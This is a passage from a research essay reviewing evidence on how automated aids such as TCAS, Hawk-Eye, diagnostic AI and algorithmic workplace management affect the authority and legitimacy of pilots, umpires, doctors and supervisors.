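For those few seconds, TCAS is no longer decision support in the usual sense, because the pilot has lost most of the right to reject its recommendations. This is close to what Raz meant by authority. The BFU accepted that in principle the pilot should have the final decision, but argued that the pilot has no better basis for deciding than what TCAS provides. The order is also supposed to replace the pilot's own weighing of reasons, since a crew that stopped to check with the controller could run out of time to act.

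A rule that gives the machine precedence deals only with the last half-minute of a failure that began much earlier. In *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Johnson (2004) thought the investigators had paid too little attention to how the Swiss prepared for maintenance that left a controller without his usual aids.

### How often pilots comply

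Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to study how pilots respond to TCAS orders. Within eight seconds, crews had followed 38 per cent of the orders correctly. In 34 per cent of cases the aircraft was moving the wrong way, and in most of the rest the response was too weak. Of the orders that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews had followed 55 per cent at 12 seconds, and in 18 per cent the aircraft was still moving the wrong way. Crews followed plain orders to climb or descend least often, at 20 to 25 per cent after eight seconds.

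Some of the apparent non-compliance comes from how responses are scored. An aircraft that is climbing when its crew hear "descend" may need more than eight seconds to reach the required rate, however quickly the pilot reacts. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, therefore added a second method that allowed for reaction time and the limits of acceleration. They still concluded that crews had flown a substantial number of orders incorrectly. Airline pilots did better than cargo, military and business-jet crews. Aircraft whose crews followed the order correctly passed each other with more vertical space.

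The low compliance in these figures is poor evidence of low legitimacy, because a pilot can fully accept that TCAS has the right of way and still get the manoeuvre wrong. The researchers did not study why pilots failed to comply, but several innocent reasons are likely. Two-thirds of the orders told crews to level off, and pilots often increased their climb or descent when they should have reduced it, which seems unlikely to be deliberate. Pilots also get little practice. TCAS gave one order for every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot flying 850 hours a year, as the DHL captain had, could expect one about every eight years.

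Some pilots still follow the controller over TCAS. Learmount, a FlightGlobal journalist, described a later incident in which a Boeing 767 pilot ignored a TCAS instruction to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while the other aircraft's crew followed a TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

Manufacturers have responded partly by reducing what pilots have to do. Airbus, for example, offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre using the autopilot and flight director.

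Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule has cost controllers any authority in ordinary traffic, but there are reasons to doubt that it has. Most pilots go years without an occasion to disregard a controller, and the rule specifies exactly how far they should deviate when they do. The controllers' federation, IFATCA, also supports the rule. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, it and the international pilots' federation called the low compliance with TCAS alarming and urged better training for both professions. Controllers who thought the system was undermining them would have little reason to campaign for greater compliance. But a federation's statement is weak evidence of how an individual controller feels after a crew has disregarded an instruction, and it is no evidence of what the crew then think of the controller.

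### Umpires and the camera

Sport offers better measurements, because cameras can show whether the official or the machine was right. Before 2006, professional tennis players could not challenge an umpire's line calls on hard courts or grass. In March of that year, the men's tour let players at a tournament in Florida appeal to Hawk-Eye, which uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. Players have two or three challenges per set and keep any that succeed. The umpire, both players and the crowd see the result on a large screen.

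*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, examines how Hawk-Eye review changed tennis officials' own calls. Hawk-Eye had been recording at some tournaments before players could appeal to it, so the researchers could check calls from both periods against the same standard. They compared 109 men's singles matches played without review to 589 played with it. They worked out the officials' original calls by combining ball positions with records of challenges, and checked this method against match videos.

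The data show no sign that officials concentrated less when they knew a camera would catch their mistakes, which had been one worry about review. For balls landing within 100 millimetres of a line, first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review, a fall of about 8 per cent, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Officials became more willing to call close balls in, which changed the kind of mistake they made much more than the number. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres out, they wrongly called it in 8.6 percentage points more often than before, up from about a quarter of the time. When it landed up to 20 millimetres in, they wrongly called it out 4.1 points less often.

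The likely reason is that reversing a wrong "out" call gives the players something new to argue about in front of the crowd. If Hawk-Eye shows that a ball called in was really out, that normally settles the point. But a call of "out" stops the rally, so if the ball was really in, the chair umpire has to judge whether the player could have returned it, and then award the point or order a replay. The pattern within matches fits this explanation. After a public reversal, officials shifted away from the kind of mistake they had just made, and they shifted further after a wrong "out" than after a wrong "in".

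The comparison has weaknesses. Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. When the researchers kept only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the shift in calls shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not identify individual umpires. However, a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

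If the explanation is right, the officials kept the right to make the first call but used it partly to avoid trouble. A simple count of errors would not show this drawback of public correction. Review also left most mistakes uncorrected, because players had to notice them and choose to challenge. Among mistaken calls within 100 millimetres of a line, challenges corrected about a third of the wrong "in" calls and a fifth of the wrong "out" calls.

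Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement for its 2026 season. The umpire behind home plate still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher, and nobody on the bench, can immediately appeal to a camera system. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. In a trial during spring training in 2025, players won about half of their challenges. The scoreboard shows each result to the whole stadium, so the crowd saw umpires confirmed about as often as corrected.

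Two early studies of the 2026 system, both cited by Almog and colleagues, suggest that umpires respond much as tennis officials did. Michopoulos and colleagues found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' threshold for calls during a game. Lee and colleagues found that umpires briefly adjust their close calls after one is overturned. Like the tennis study, these studies are about calls, so they leave open whether players respect an umpire less after watching a camera correct him, or more because they now have a fair way to appeal. Tyler's work on procedural justice would suggest that they respect him more.

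### Why a controller or an umpire is not a boss

Cases involving controllers and umpires cannot show whether a supermarket supervisor's relationship with her staff would survive a machine that makes better decisions than she does. A controller's instructions bind a crew, but the controller does not hire, assess or promote them, and the captain remains responsible for the aircraft. An umpire can penalise a player during a match but has no say over the player's career afterwards. Supermarket staff depend on their supervisor for shifts and references, and they see her make decisions every day.

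The Tupolev's copilot is the closest thing to a subordinate in these cases. He was right, and TCAS supported him, but to the others he was setting his opinion against the chief pilot's. The BFU noted that nobody in the cockpit mentioned that TCAS had priority over the controller. Under a clear rule, the copilot could have cited the rule, and the chief pilot could have reversed the descent without conceding that a junior colleague had better judgement. We can only guess whether the chief pilot would have listened, but an agreed rule makes it easier for a subordinate to object and for a leader to give way.

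Such rules are easiest to write where the machine's task is narrow and someone can check the answer, such as whether a ball landed in or whether two aircraft are converging. A supervisor's roster also involves judgements that cannot be checked this way. A company could still write a rule about whose decision stands, but the machine's accuracy would not be enough to justify it.

A written division of authority doesn't necessarily last, either. Since 2025, the men's tennis tour has used cameras instead of line judges to make the line calls as the ball lands, though the chair umpire still runs the match.

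## 2007 onwards: how colleagues and patients judge doctors who consult a machine

Few doctors work under anything like the TCAS rule. A doctor with a diagnostic program usually chooses whether to consult it and whether to follow it, and patients and colleagues can judge both choices. Psychologists have measured those judgements since the 2000s, mostly in vignette experiments. Participants have usually rated doctors who consult a machine as less capable than doctors who don't. Most participants were patients, members of the public or fellow clinicians, and few were juniors judging a senior.

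### Early experiments with diagnostic aids

*Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments. In two of them, students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Each read about a doctor who used no computer aid, an unspecified one, or one from a prestigious medical centre. They then rated the visit on five criteria, of which the researchers considered diagnostic ability the most important. A third experiment made the same comparison with 74 patients in a clinic waiting room. The doctor without an aid always received the highest rating for diagnostic ability, even when the other doctor's aid came from a prestigious medical centre.

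Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether asking for any kind of help makes a doctor look unsure. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, they compared an unaided doctor with one who used a computer and one who asked an expert colleague. Readers rated the doctor who used the computer below the unaided one, but they did not mark down the doctor who asked a colleague. Shaffer suggested to American Medical News (2013) that the computer might intrude on the patient-doctor relationship. She also thought the written format might exaggerate the effect, because readers saw no white coat or medical degrees on the wall.

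Arkes told the trade magazine For The Record that a doctor whose patients are less satisfied has less authority "to encourage or compel compliance". The inference is plausible, but the experiments collected ratings of imaginary doctors and did not measure whether patients took their medication. Patients are also free to refuse treatment, whereas a junior doctor on a ward round is not free to refuse an instruction.

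### Following and overriding the advice

*How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023) describes two experiments by Pezzo and Pezzo on how people judge doctors who follow or defy a diagnostic aid. In the first, psychology students read about an aid that was right more often than doctors in general. They considered a doctor who followed it and missed the diagnosis less negligent than one who made the same mistake without an aid. But when the diagnosis was right, they thought less of the decision if the doctor had followed the aid than if no aid was involved. In the second experiment, medical and other students judged a doctor whose error had killed a patient. They blamed the doctor more for defying the aid than for following it.

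In Nurek and Kostopoulou's own experiment, 730 British adults each imagined seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consulted an NHS-approved program, which listed possible diagnoses, one of them serious, and recommended a test to rule that one out. The doctor then either ordered the test or didn't. When the test was non-invasive, respondents were about 20 points more satisfied, on a scale of 0 to 100, if the doctor followed the recommendation. After they learned the actual diagnosis, the gap was about 17 points if the illness was harmless and 31 if it was serious. Respondents who were more worried were less satisfied with a doctor who overrode the program.

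The result doesn't contradict the earlier penalty, because every doctor in this experiment consulted the program, leaving no unaided doctor for comparison. It may also have less to do with the program than it seems. Respondents were more satisfied when the program proposed an invasive test than when it proposed a non-invasive one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, perhaps because they wanted a thorough doctor. A doctor who skipped the test withheld a check that might have found something serious.

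Even so, the two sets of findings put a senior doctor in an awkward position. She looks most skilled if she never consults the program, but once she has consulted it in front of others, following it is safer for her reputation. She shares the credit with the program if she follows it and is right, but she takes more of the blame if she overrides it and is wrong.

### The penalty with generative AI

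Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, repeated the basic comparison with working clinicians. In August and September 2024 they invited about 4,000 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, and 276 completed the survey. Each read one of three accounts of a doctor who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug to lower blood sugar. In one the doctor used no AI, in another the doctor used generative AI as the main decision tool, and in the last the doctor used it as an extra check. The recommendation was identical in all three. The average ratings were:

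| Rating of the doctor | No AI | AI as a check | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Competence ratings fell by 2.28 points for the doctor who relied on AI. This is about 1.6 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change of wording in a short text. Presenting the AI as a check recovered about half the loss on each measure, but the doctor was still rated about a point lower on competence than one who had used no AI. This remaining penalty is odd, because a doctor who reaches a decision and then checks it has done everything the unaided doctor did, plus the check.

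The clinical skill score averaged two questions, one on how well the doctor managed the case and one on whether the new drug was appropriate. The answers were closely correlated (0.86), so the clinicians apparently thought less of the same prescription when AI had helped to produce it. They still rated generative AI's help with accuracy slightly above neutral, at 4.30 out of 7, and a version customised for their own hospitals at 4.96. Yang and colleagues suggest that observers give the tool some of the credit for a good decision and so give the doctor less, much as Pezzo and Pezzo's students did.

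Members of the public penalised doctors less for using AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults a made-up advertisement for a family doctor. Each saw one version, which either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, average competence fell from 3.85 without AI to 3.71 for administration, 3.66 for diagnosis and 3.58 for treatment. Trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66, and empathy fell too. Willingness to book an appointment fell most, from 3.61 to 3.15 for treatment. The differences ranged from 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small.

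Most tellingly, people who read that the doctor used AI only for administration still rated the doctor as less competent and less trustworthy, even though software that handles appointments or paperwork has no bearing on whether a doctor can recognise pneumonia. In the University of Würzburg's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers speculated that people may fear that doctors will trust AI blindly.

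The clinicians' harsher ratings don't prove that professionals judge doctors who use AI more harshly than patients do, because the two studies tested different things. Yang and colleagues described a doctor making a particular decision with AI, while Reis and colleagues added one line to an advertisement. Yang and colleagues also surveyed only clinicians who chose to respond, all from one hospital system, about one routine case.

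Other experiments have found little or no penalty. Zondag and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, compared doctors with and without decision support in a high-risk and a low-risk case. In the high-risk case, the median competence rating was 5.8 out of 7 without the system and 5.6 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The median integrity rating was also slightly lower with the system, at 6.0 compared with 6.3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both differences are in the same direction as the penalty in the other studies, so the experiment is better evidence that the penalty can be small than that it is absent.

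### Doctors who make up their own minds first

Patients' trust in a doctor seems to depend more on how the doctor uses AI than on whether the doctor uses it. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye clinic. The doctor used no AI, AI that highlighted features in images of the retina, or AI that also took over part of the interpretation by suggesting a diagnosis. Average trust in the doctor's decisions, out of 7, was 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis.

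Many participants wrote that they would prefer the doctor to reach a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. They worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 570 people and varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, trust was 0.64 points lower with a suggested diagnosis than with highlighting. When the doctor formed a view first, the gap shrank to about 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant.

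In the first experiment, willingness to follow the doctor's advice was less affected than trust and did not differ significantly between the three versions. In the second, it was about half a point lower for the diagnostic AI when the doctor used it from the start. People may therefore trust a doctor less and still intend to follow the advice, but the evidence from these two experiments is mixed.

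Most participants were in their twenties. The researchers deliberately left out whether the doctor and the AI agreed, so the experiments cover how a doctor's independence looks to patients, but not what patients think when the AI contradicts a view the doctor reached independently.

### What juniors think of seniors

Yang and colleagues' sample included people who take instructions from senior doctors. There were 28 residents and fellows (doctors still in specialist training) and 60 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, many of whom work under a doctor's supervision. But the paper does not report ratings by rank, and its table of participants seems to count the trainees among the physicians. With three versions of the story, about nine trainees would have read each one, which is too few to tell whether trainees judge a doctor who uses AI more harshly than senior colleagues do.

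Judgments by peers and patients are an imperfect guide to how junior doctors judge their seniors. Yang and colleagues were interested in peer reputation because it affects referrals. A clinician who thinks poorly of a colleague can send patients elsewhere, and a patient can find another doctor, but a resident usually can't choose the attending physician (the senior doctor who supervises the case) and may need that doctor's good opinion to advance. The resident also sees the attending handle dozens of patients, so one use of AI is a small part of what the resident knows about the attending. But residents are partly there to learn from the attending, so a loss of perceived competence could matter more to them than to peers or patients.

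In the fourth of the 2007 experiments, which comes closest to testing juniors, Arkes and colleagues had 131 third- and fourth-year medical students read about a doctor who used no aid, followed an aid, or treated the patient more or less aggressively than the aid recommended. The students again gave the doctor without an aid the highest rating for diagnostic ability. Even doctors who defied the aid were rated lower, so consulting it seems to explain some of the drop. But the students were rating a stranger's skill, and skill is only one reason juniors accept a senior's decision.

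*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) asked a question closer to legitimacy, about a treatment decision on which a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagreed. Of 833 students, 82.5 per cent agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail, and 8.4 per cent that the algorithm's should. Most of these students therefore did not think that accuracy alone gave the algorithm the right to decide. They may also have assumed that the doctor knew things about the patient that the algorithm didn't. As future doctors, they were also defending an authority they expected to hold.

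More recent findings are similar, but they depend on what the machine recommends. *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (2026) reports a survey in which 90 per cent of medical students and 94 per cent of ophthalmologists trusted human judgement over AI when the two conflicted. But 77 to 79 per cent of participants sided with the AI when it advised against surgery that the clinician recommended, while 91 per cent sided with the clinician when the AI recommended surgery and the clinician advised against it. Participants apparently preferred whichever adviser was more cautious. A senior surgeon who operates against an AI's advice would therefore find it harder to keep the team's confidence than one who declines to operate when the AI recommends it.

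Juniors can also do as they are told without being convinced. In interviews for *Integrating training in evidence-based medicine and shared decision-making* (2024), six junior doctors said they were rarely involved in decisions and followed the consultant's lead whether or not evidence supported it. One expected that consultants, if questioned, would have answered that "this is just part of my experience". The evidence was published research and guidelines, not AI, but an AI recommendation would enter the same hierarchy. This deference fits the Weberian prediction that authority based on rank persists when a better adviser is available. It could also occur if juniors had stopped believing that the consultant should decide but saw no safe way to say so.

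### When a senior ignores good advice

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, measured how much doctors discount AI when they have no reason to think it less accurate than a familiar test. They surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors at the end of 2025. Each doctor read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, then saw a positive or negative result and gave a new estimate. For some doctors, the result came from a urine dipstick, a common quick test. For others, it came from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory finding from the patient's medical history and the dipstick result.

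The researchers told both groups that the test they were given detected 80 per cent of infections and correctly cleared 60 per cent of patients without one. With those figures, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative result cuts them to a third. A doctor who first put the chance of infection at 50 per cent should move to about 67 per cent after a positive result and 25 per cent after a negative one, whichever test produced it.

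The doctors moved their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average for the dipstick, and by 7.6 points (41 per cent) less for the AI. Much of the difference came from doctors who barely reacted to the AI. About 34 per cent of those who saw AI results changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with about 7 per cent of those who saw dipstick results. The remaining doctors responded to a positive AI result as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick.

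Doctors had more trouble with negative results. Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick for white blood cells is good evidence against infection, and they gave it the right weight, but they gave a negative AI result only about half the weight it deserved. After a negative result, doctors who saw the AI were also 38 per cent less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription than doctors who saw the dipstick. A senior who ignores the AI can therefore do avoidable harm, such as giving a patient unnecessary antibiotics.

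These doctors answered a survey and had no juniors watching them, so a wish to look independent in front of staff is an unlikely explanation. When asked what they had considered, the doctors who ignored the AI tended to say they were sceptical of it or couldn't see how it reached its result. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Nobody mentioned liability. The researchers think this may be because malpractice suits are practically absent under Denmark's compensation system. In a hospital, concern for reputation could also discourage use, because a consultant who expects colleagues to react as the clinicians in Yang and colleagues' study did has a reason to be seen relying on AI as little as possible.

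Whether a senior doctor loses juniors' respect by ignoring the AI depends on whether the juniors are also sceptical of it. In the Danish sample, doctors' age did not predict whether they used the AI, so a trainee in such a practice might well agree with a senior who dismisses its result.

Specialists and trainees differed more in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), in which clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors accepted the AI's in 66 per cent of cases, senior residents in 84 per cent and junior residents in 80 per cent. When clinicians accepted it, 96 per cent of their final diagnoses were correct. The professors rejected it in 26 cases, and in 15 of those their final diagnosis was wrong.

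These numbers are small, but the professors had reason to be more confident in themselves. Their rejections were right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for the junior residents. Still, a resident who follows the AI's answer when the professor rejects it will see the professor proved wrong more often than right. The professor's authority seems most likely to erode in that situation. None of these studies had residents watch this happen and then separately rate the professor's skill and right to decide.

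How the professor explains the rejection may also matter a great deal, as Tyler's work would suggest. Residents can check the claim that the AI did not account for a patient's recent ear surgery, but not an appeal to decades of experience.

### Familiarity, proof and knowing the doctor

In the newest large experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 American adults advertisements for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never used it. People who saw the doctors with AI rated them less competent and less warm, were less willing to follow their treatment plans, and were more likely to want a second opinion. The doctor's age, sex and race made little difference to the size of the penalty, but participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older ones did on almost every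 measure. Shaffer had expected the opposite age pattern in 2013, telling American Medical News that if college students, who had grown up with digital technology, marked down doctors for using a computer, their parents and grandparents would probably do so more.

The researchers suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limitations. But they had not planned the age comparison in advance, and they did not show that familiarity caused the difference. The advertisement that promised "never" to use AI may also have widened the gap between the two groups by appealing to people who dislike AI. These results give no reason to expect the penalty to disappear as a younger generation takes over.

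Among the Danish doctors too, those who knew generative AI were no more likely to use the diagnostic tool's results, although those in clinics with more email and video consultations were. The doctors interpreted the dipstick correctly because their training had taught them how. Familiarity with a particular tool and practice in interpreting it may therefore matter more than general experience with chatbots.

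Less research has examined how proof that the machine is better affects these judgements, and the little evidence available is not encouraging for doctors. Pezzo and Pezzo told participants that the aid was right more often than doctors, and a doctor who followed it correctly still received less credit. The Danish doctors knew how accurate the AI was, and many ignored it anyway. None of these experiments let raters see the machine outperform a particular doctor week after week, as the supermarket staff can with their supervisor's forecasts. Such a record might reduce the penalty for consulting the machine by making it look sensible, or it might equally make people wonder what the doctor adds.

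How people judge a doctor who uses AI may depend more on how well they know the doctor than on how well they know the AI. In focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), patients generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some would think better of a doctor who kept up with new technology. Long relationships with their doctors contributed to this confidence. People often predict their own reactions badly, but the finding is a reason to expect that using AI harms a doctor's standing less on a ward, where staff know each other, than in an advertisement for a stranger.

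Some patients now compare their doctor's opinion with AI's. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) reports that patients who saw the two agree tended to trust their doctor more, though patients who already trusted their doctor may have been more likely to see agreement. When the two disagreed, which was uncommon, patients rarely sided with the AI. Most asked the doctor to explain, reinterpreted the AI's answer in light of the explanation, or went to another doctor.

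## 2015 onwards: supervisors in workplaces run by algorithms

Most doctors can choose whether to open a diagnostic program, but a warehouse supervisor has no choice about the tracking software that measures staff throughout the shift. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, or to discipline workers. An early study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in 2015 looked at Uber and Lyft drivers, whose app assigned their work and evaluated them.

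Ride-hailing is a poor place to study whether algorithms weaken supervisors' authority, because it has so few supervisors. *Algorithmic Management* (Benlian, Wiener and Cram, 2022) notes that most of Uber's roughly 3.5 million drivers never deal with an Uber manager. They may resent the app, but they have no boss whose standing it could damage. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) adds that Uber and Deliveroo started as new companies, with no earlier relationship between managers and staff. Shops and warehouses already have bosses when the software arrives, and it usually takes over only a few of their tasks, partly because such systems are expensive and their returns uncertain.

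Ordinary employers now use these systems widely. In an OECD survey, up to 90 per cent of American companies used some form of algorithmic management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. Haaga-Helia, a Finnish university of applied sciences, reports these figures in a book on its own research from 2025 and 2026. In that research, 49 per cent of Finnish knowledge workers and experts said they had encountered AI-driven management at work. The OECD also found that American companies lean towards monitoring, and European ones towards help with planning work and setting goals. The national and regional totals are a weak guide to what supervisors have lost, because they count a shop that forecasts customer numbers the same as a warehouse that times every movement.

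### What the software does and what the supervisor still does

Amazon's warehouses are the best-studied example. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) followed workers' online communities for two years and interviewed 16 workers. Once a worker scans their badge at the start of a shift, a scanner records every item, shelf and container they handle and the time between scans. Software turns this into a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour, which appears on a monitor at the workstation and on the manager's laptop. In online discussions, workers said that newly hired pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, had to meet a rate of just over 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. Missing the required rate can lead to discipline or dismissal.

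The software also logs "time off task" when more than three to five minutes pass without activity. It doesn't record why the scans stopped, though the conveyor may have broken down or the scanner may have logged the worker out. The manager asks for an explanation, then clears the record, lets it stand or gives a warning. One worker said that more than two hours of uncleared time would mean instant dismissal. Some jobs, such as bringing empty containers to the pickers, involve no scanning, so somebody has to enter them by hand. Managers can also edit the record of how an employee spent the day.

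In shops, scheduling software uses past sales and seasonal patterns to predict how busy each hour will be, and assigns staff to match, often in short shifts at short notice. In call centres, software analyses agents' voices to assess whether they sound empathetic enough, and some systems coach them on tone during the call. The supermarket supervisor, who still writes and signs her own plan, has kept more of her job than many other supervisors.

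### How supervisors lose standing

Supervisors used to know things that neither their staff nor head office could easily find out, such as who worked fast and why the packing line kept stalling. Now workers can see their own rate on a screen, and head office can see everyone's.

*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) examines how head office gained detailed knowledge of work at its sites in a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, as the company introduced software that analyses manual work. For two weeks at a site, some workers wore sensors, and engineers fixed more sensors around the building. The software recognised movements such as walking, lifting and bending, and calculated walking distances and waiting times. The head of central production management complained that much of the company's earlier knowledge had come from "gut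 feeling". With these measurements, engineers at head office could compare sites in detail, and the best sites' figures were to become targets for the rest. A local manager who blames a slow line on the building's layout now has to convince people who have measurements of the building.

Local managers kept some power because the engineers needed them to describe the work beforehand and to judge whether the results were plausible. Krzywdzinski and colleagues call the effect on the balance of power between head office and local managers ambivalent.

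Supervisors may also lose knowledge and judgement of their own, as well as looking worse next to the software. Jarrahi and colleagues argue that managers develop judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, so handing decisions to software deprives them of practice. They cite a 2021 study of recruiters who used AI to find candidates. The software helped the recruiters discover new pools of talent, but they had little control over its criteria, and some missed the chance to develop their own strategies.

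Software that decides who works on Saturday, or starts a disciplinary case when a metric drops, threatens more than a supervisor's expert power, because it also takes over the rewards and punishments that make up much of her positional power. Jarrahi and colleagues therefore argue that algorithmic management can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. Managers seem to expect this. In a 2017 study the paper cites, top managers were eager to bring AI into work practices, while middle and front-line managers were less optimistic. Amazon has built a tool that rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move, but its warehouse managers have not been using it, according to *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, an article in the newsletter Shopifreaks that quotes Business Insider.

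The supervisor may also become the person who enforces "the system". *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers to describe three positions that AI can take in a chain of decisions. In hospitals it was an assistant, and the clinician still made the decision and answered for it. In banks it was an arbiter. Underwriting software approved or refused loans, and a banker had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. In the third group, which included crew members at a large chain and office staff, the AI acted as a manager. Workers were expected to follow its output and had to explain any departure from it.

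One crew member described a person who came in weekly to check that staff were following the scheduling system. Another said that such visitors nag, the crew complies for a while, and then everyone goes back to doing as they like. Tyler would predict this pattern where people obey because someone is watching. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the crew sees the checker as a leader.

People in senior jobs had to justify themselves too. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A leader who disagrees with the AI then has to make the case in front of the team, as a subordinate who disagrees with a leader normally would.

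Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, in which people answer for outcomes that the AI has decided. They cite a 2026 paper by Özdemir and colleagues, *Caught in the Loop*, which reports a similar asymmetry among frontline supervisors, who are blamed for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest. The accountability that Barnard came to emphasise does less for the legitimacy of a supervisor who answers for a roster she had no power to change, because staff gain nothing by bringing complaints to her.

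The 16 interviews suggest how this happens but can't show how often. Each position also corresponds to roughly one industry, so the banks' problem could come from banking rather than from the AI's role. The interviews focused on what workers needed from the AI and did not measure whether their bosses had lost legitimacy.

### How supervisors gain standing

Software that manages workers can weaken supervisors' authority or make supervisors more important. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger, and they studied different workplaces. In work on food distribution discussed by Cheon and Erickson, Craig Gent found that managers withdrew from the shop floor as algorithms took over and that their authority became less secure. At Amazon, Cheon and Erickson found managers who were very much present. They call them "context probers", people who look into an odd number and decide whether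 it reflects what really happened. One worker's record wrongly showed an hour of work as a break. She said she avoided trouble because she had a decent relationship with management, and that others might not be so lucky.

Workers in that position have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their manager, but this is evidence of power more than of legitimacy. Another worker said that managers sometimes believed an explanation and sometimes blamed the worker anyway. Others complained that some managers used the tracking to harass people, or hid hours in the system to make their own results look better. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers found managers, not the software, unpredictable. If Tyler is right that legitimacy depends on fair procedures, a manager who can cancel penalties gains legitimacy by cancelling them for everyone with the same excuse and loses it by cancelling them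 only for favourites.

Managers describe the same discretion more favourably. In *The Algorithm's Middlemen*, Miszczyński, Pieczka and Klimek (2026) interviewed 26 middle managers at Amazon's Polish warehouses, 14 in 2018 and 2019 and 12 between 2023 and 2025. One operations manager avoided reading out rates to workers and instead asked whether something had broken down or gone wrong. Another would discount a bad report by citing technical problems, to give the worker an excuse. In appraisals, some quoted Amazon's own "Leadership Principles" to defend employees whose numbers were weak. The managers probably describe themselves generously, since the researchers found them through personal contacts and did not interview their subordinates.

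Openly supporting workers was risky for managers. One manager took the employees' side against the rules a little too often and, by this account, lost the human resources department's support. Softening the system also takes time, and a manager said the extra work and explaining made it impossible to keep up in the long run. Managers' time is under growing pressure, at least in the United States, where Fortune (2026) reports that the average manager now oversees 12 people, after three years in which companies have reduced middle management and cited AI as a reason.

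Much of the managers' best work was also invisible. They distrusted the forecasts from headquarters, which one said could be wrong by 40 or 50 per cent. Another said that weeks of summer rain in Germany reliably brought a surge of orders, which the company's algorithms failed to anticipate. Several kept their own spreadsheets, arranged overtime or leave to suit their own predictions, and presented the result to their superiors as if it fitted the plan. In these cases the managers' judgement may have been better than the algorithms', which ought to earn them respect, but they get little credit for corrections their superiors don't know about. Miszczyński and colleagues argue that these hidden corrections make the forecasts look reliable and so strengthen the system the managers are working around.

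Workers at LogisticsCorp eventually accepted a software project that measured them with sensors, but Krzywdzinski and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly because they trusted their shift leaders and the works council, the employees' elected representatives. Most did not understand what the measurement was for. Workers repeatedly called themselves "lab rats" and doubted that the company would refrain from monitoring them. Management needed their consent because, according to the engineers, workers who distrusted a measurement left their sensors off or deliberately worked slowly, which made the data useless. German law also required management to agree the system with the works council. The agreement made participation voluntary, kept the data anonymous and ruled out measurement during breaks.

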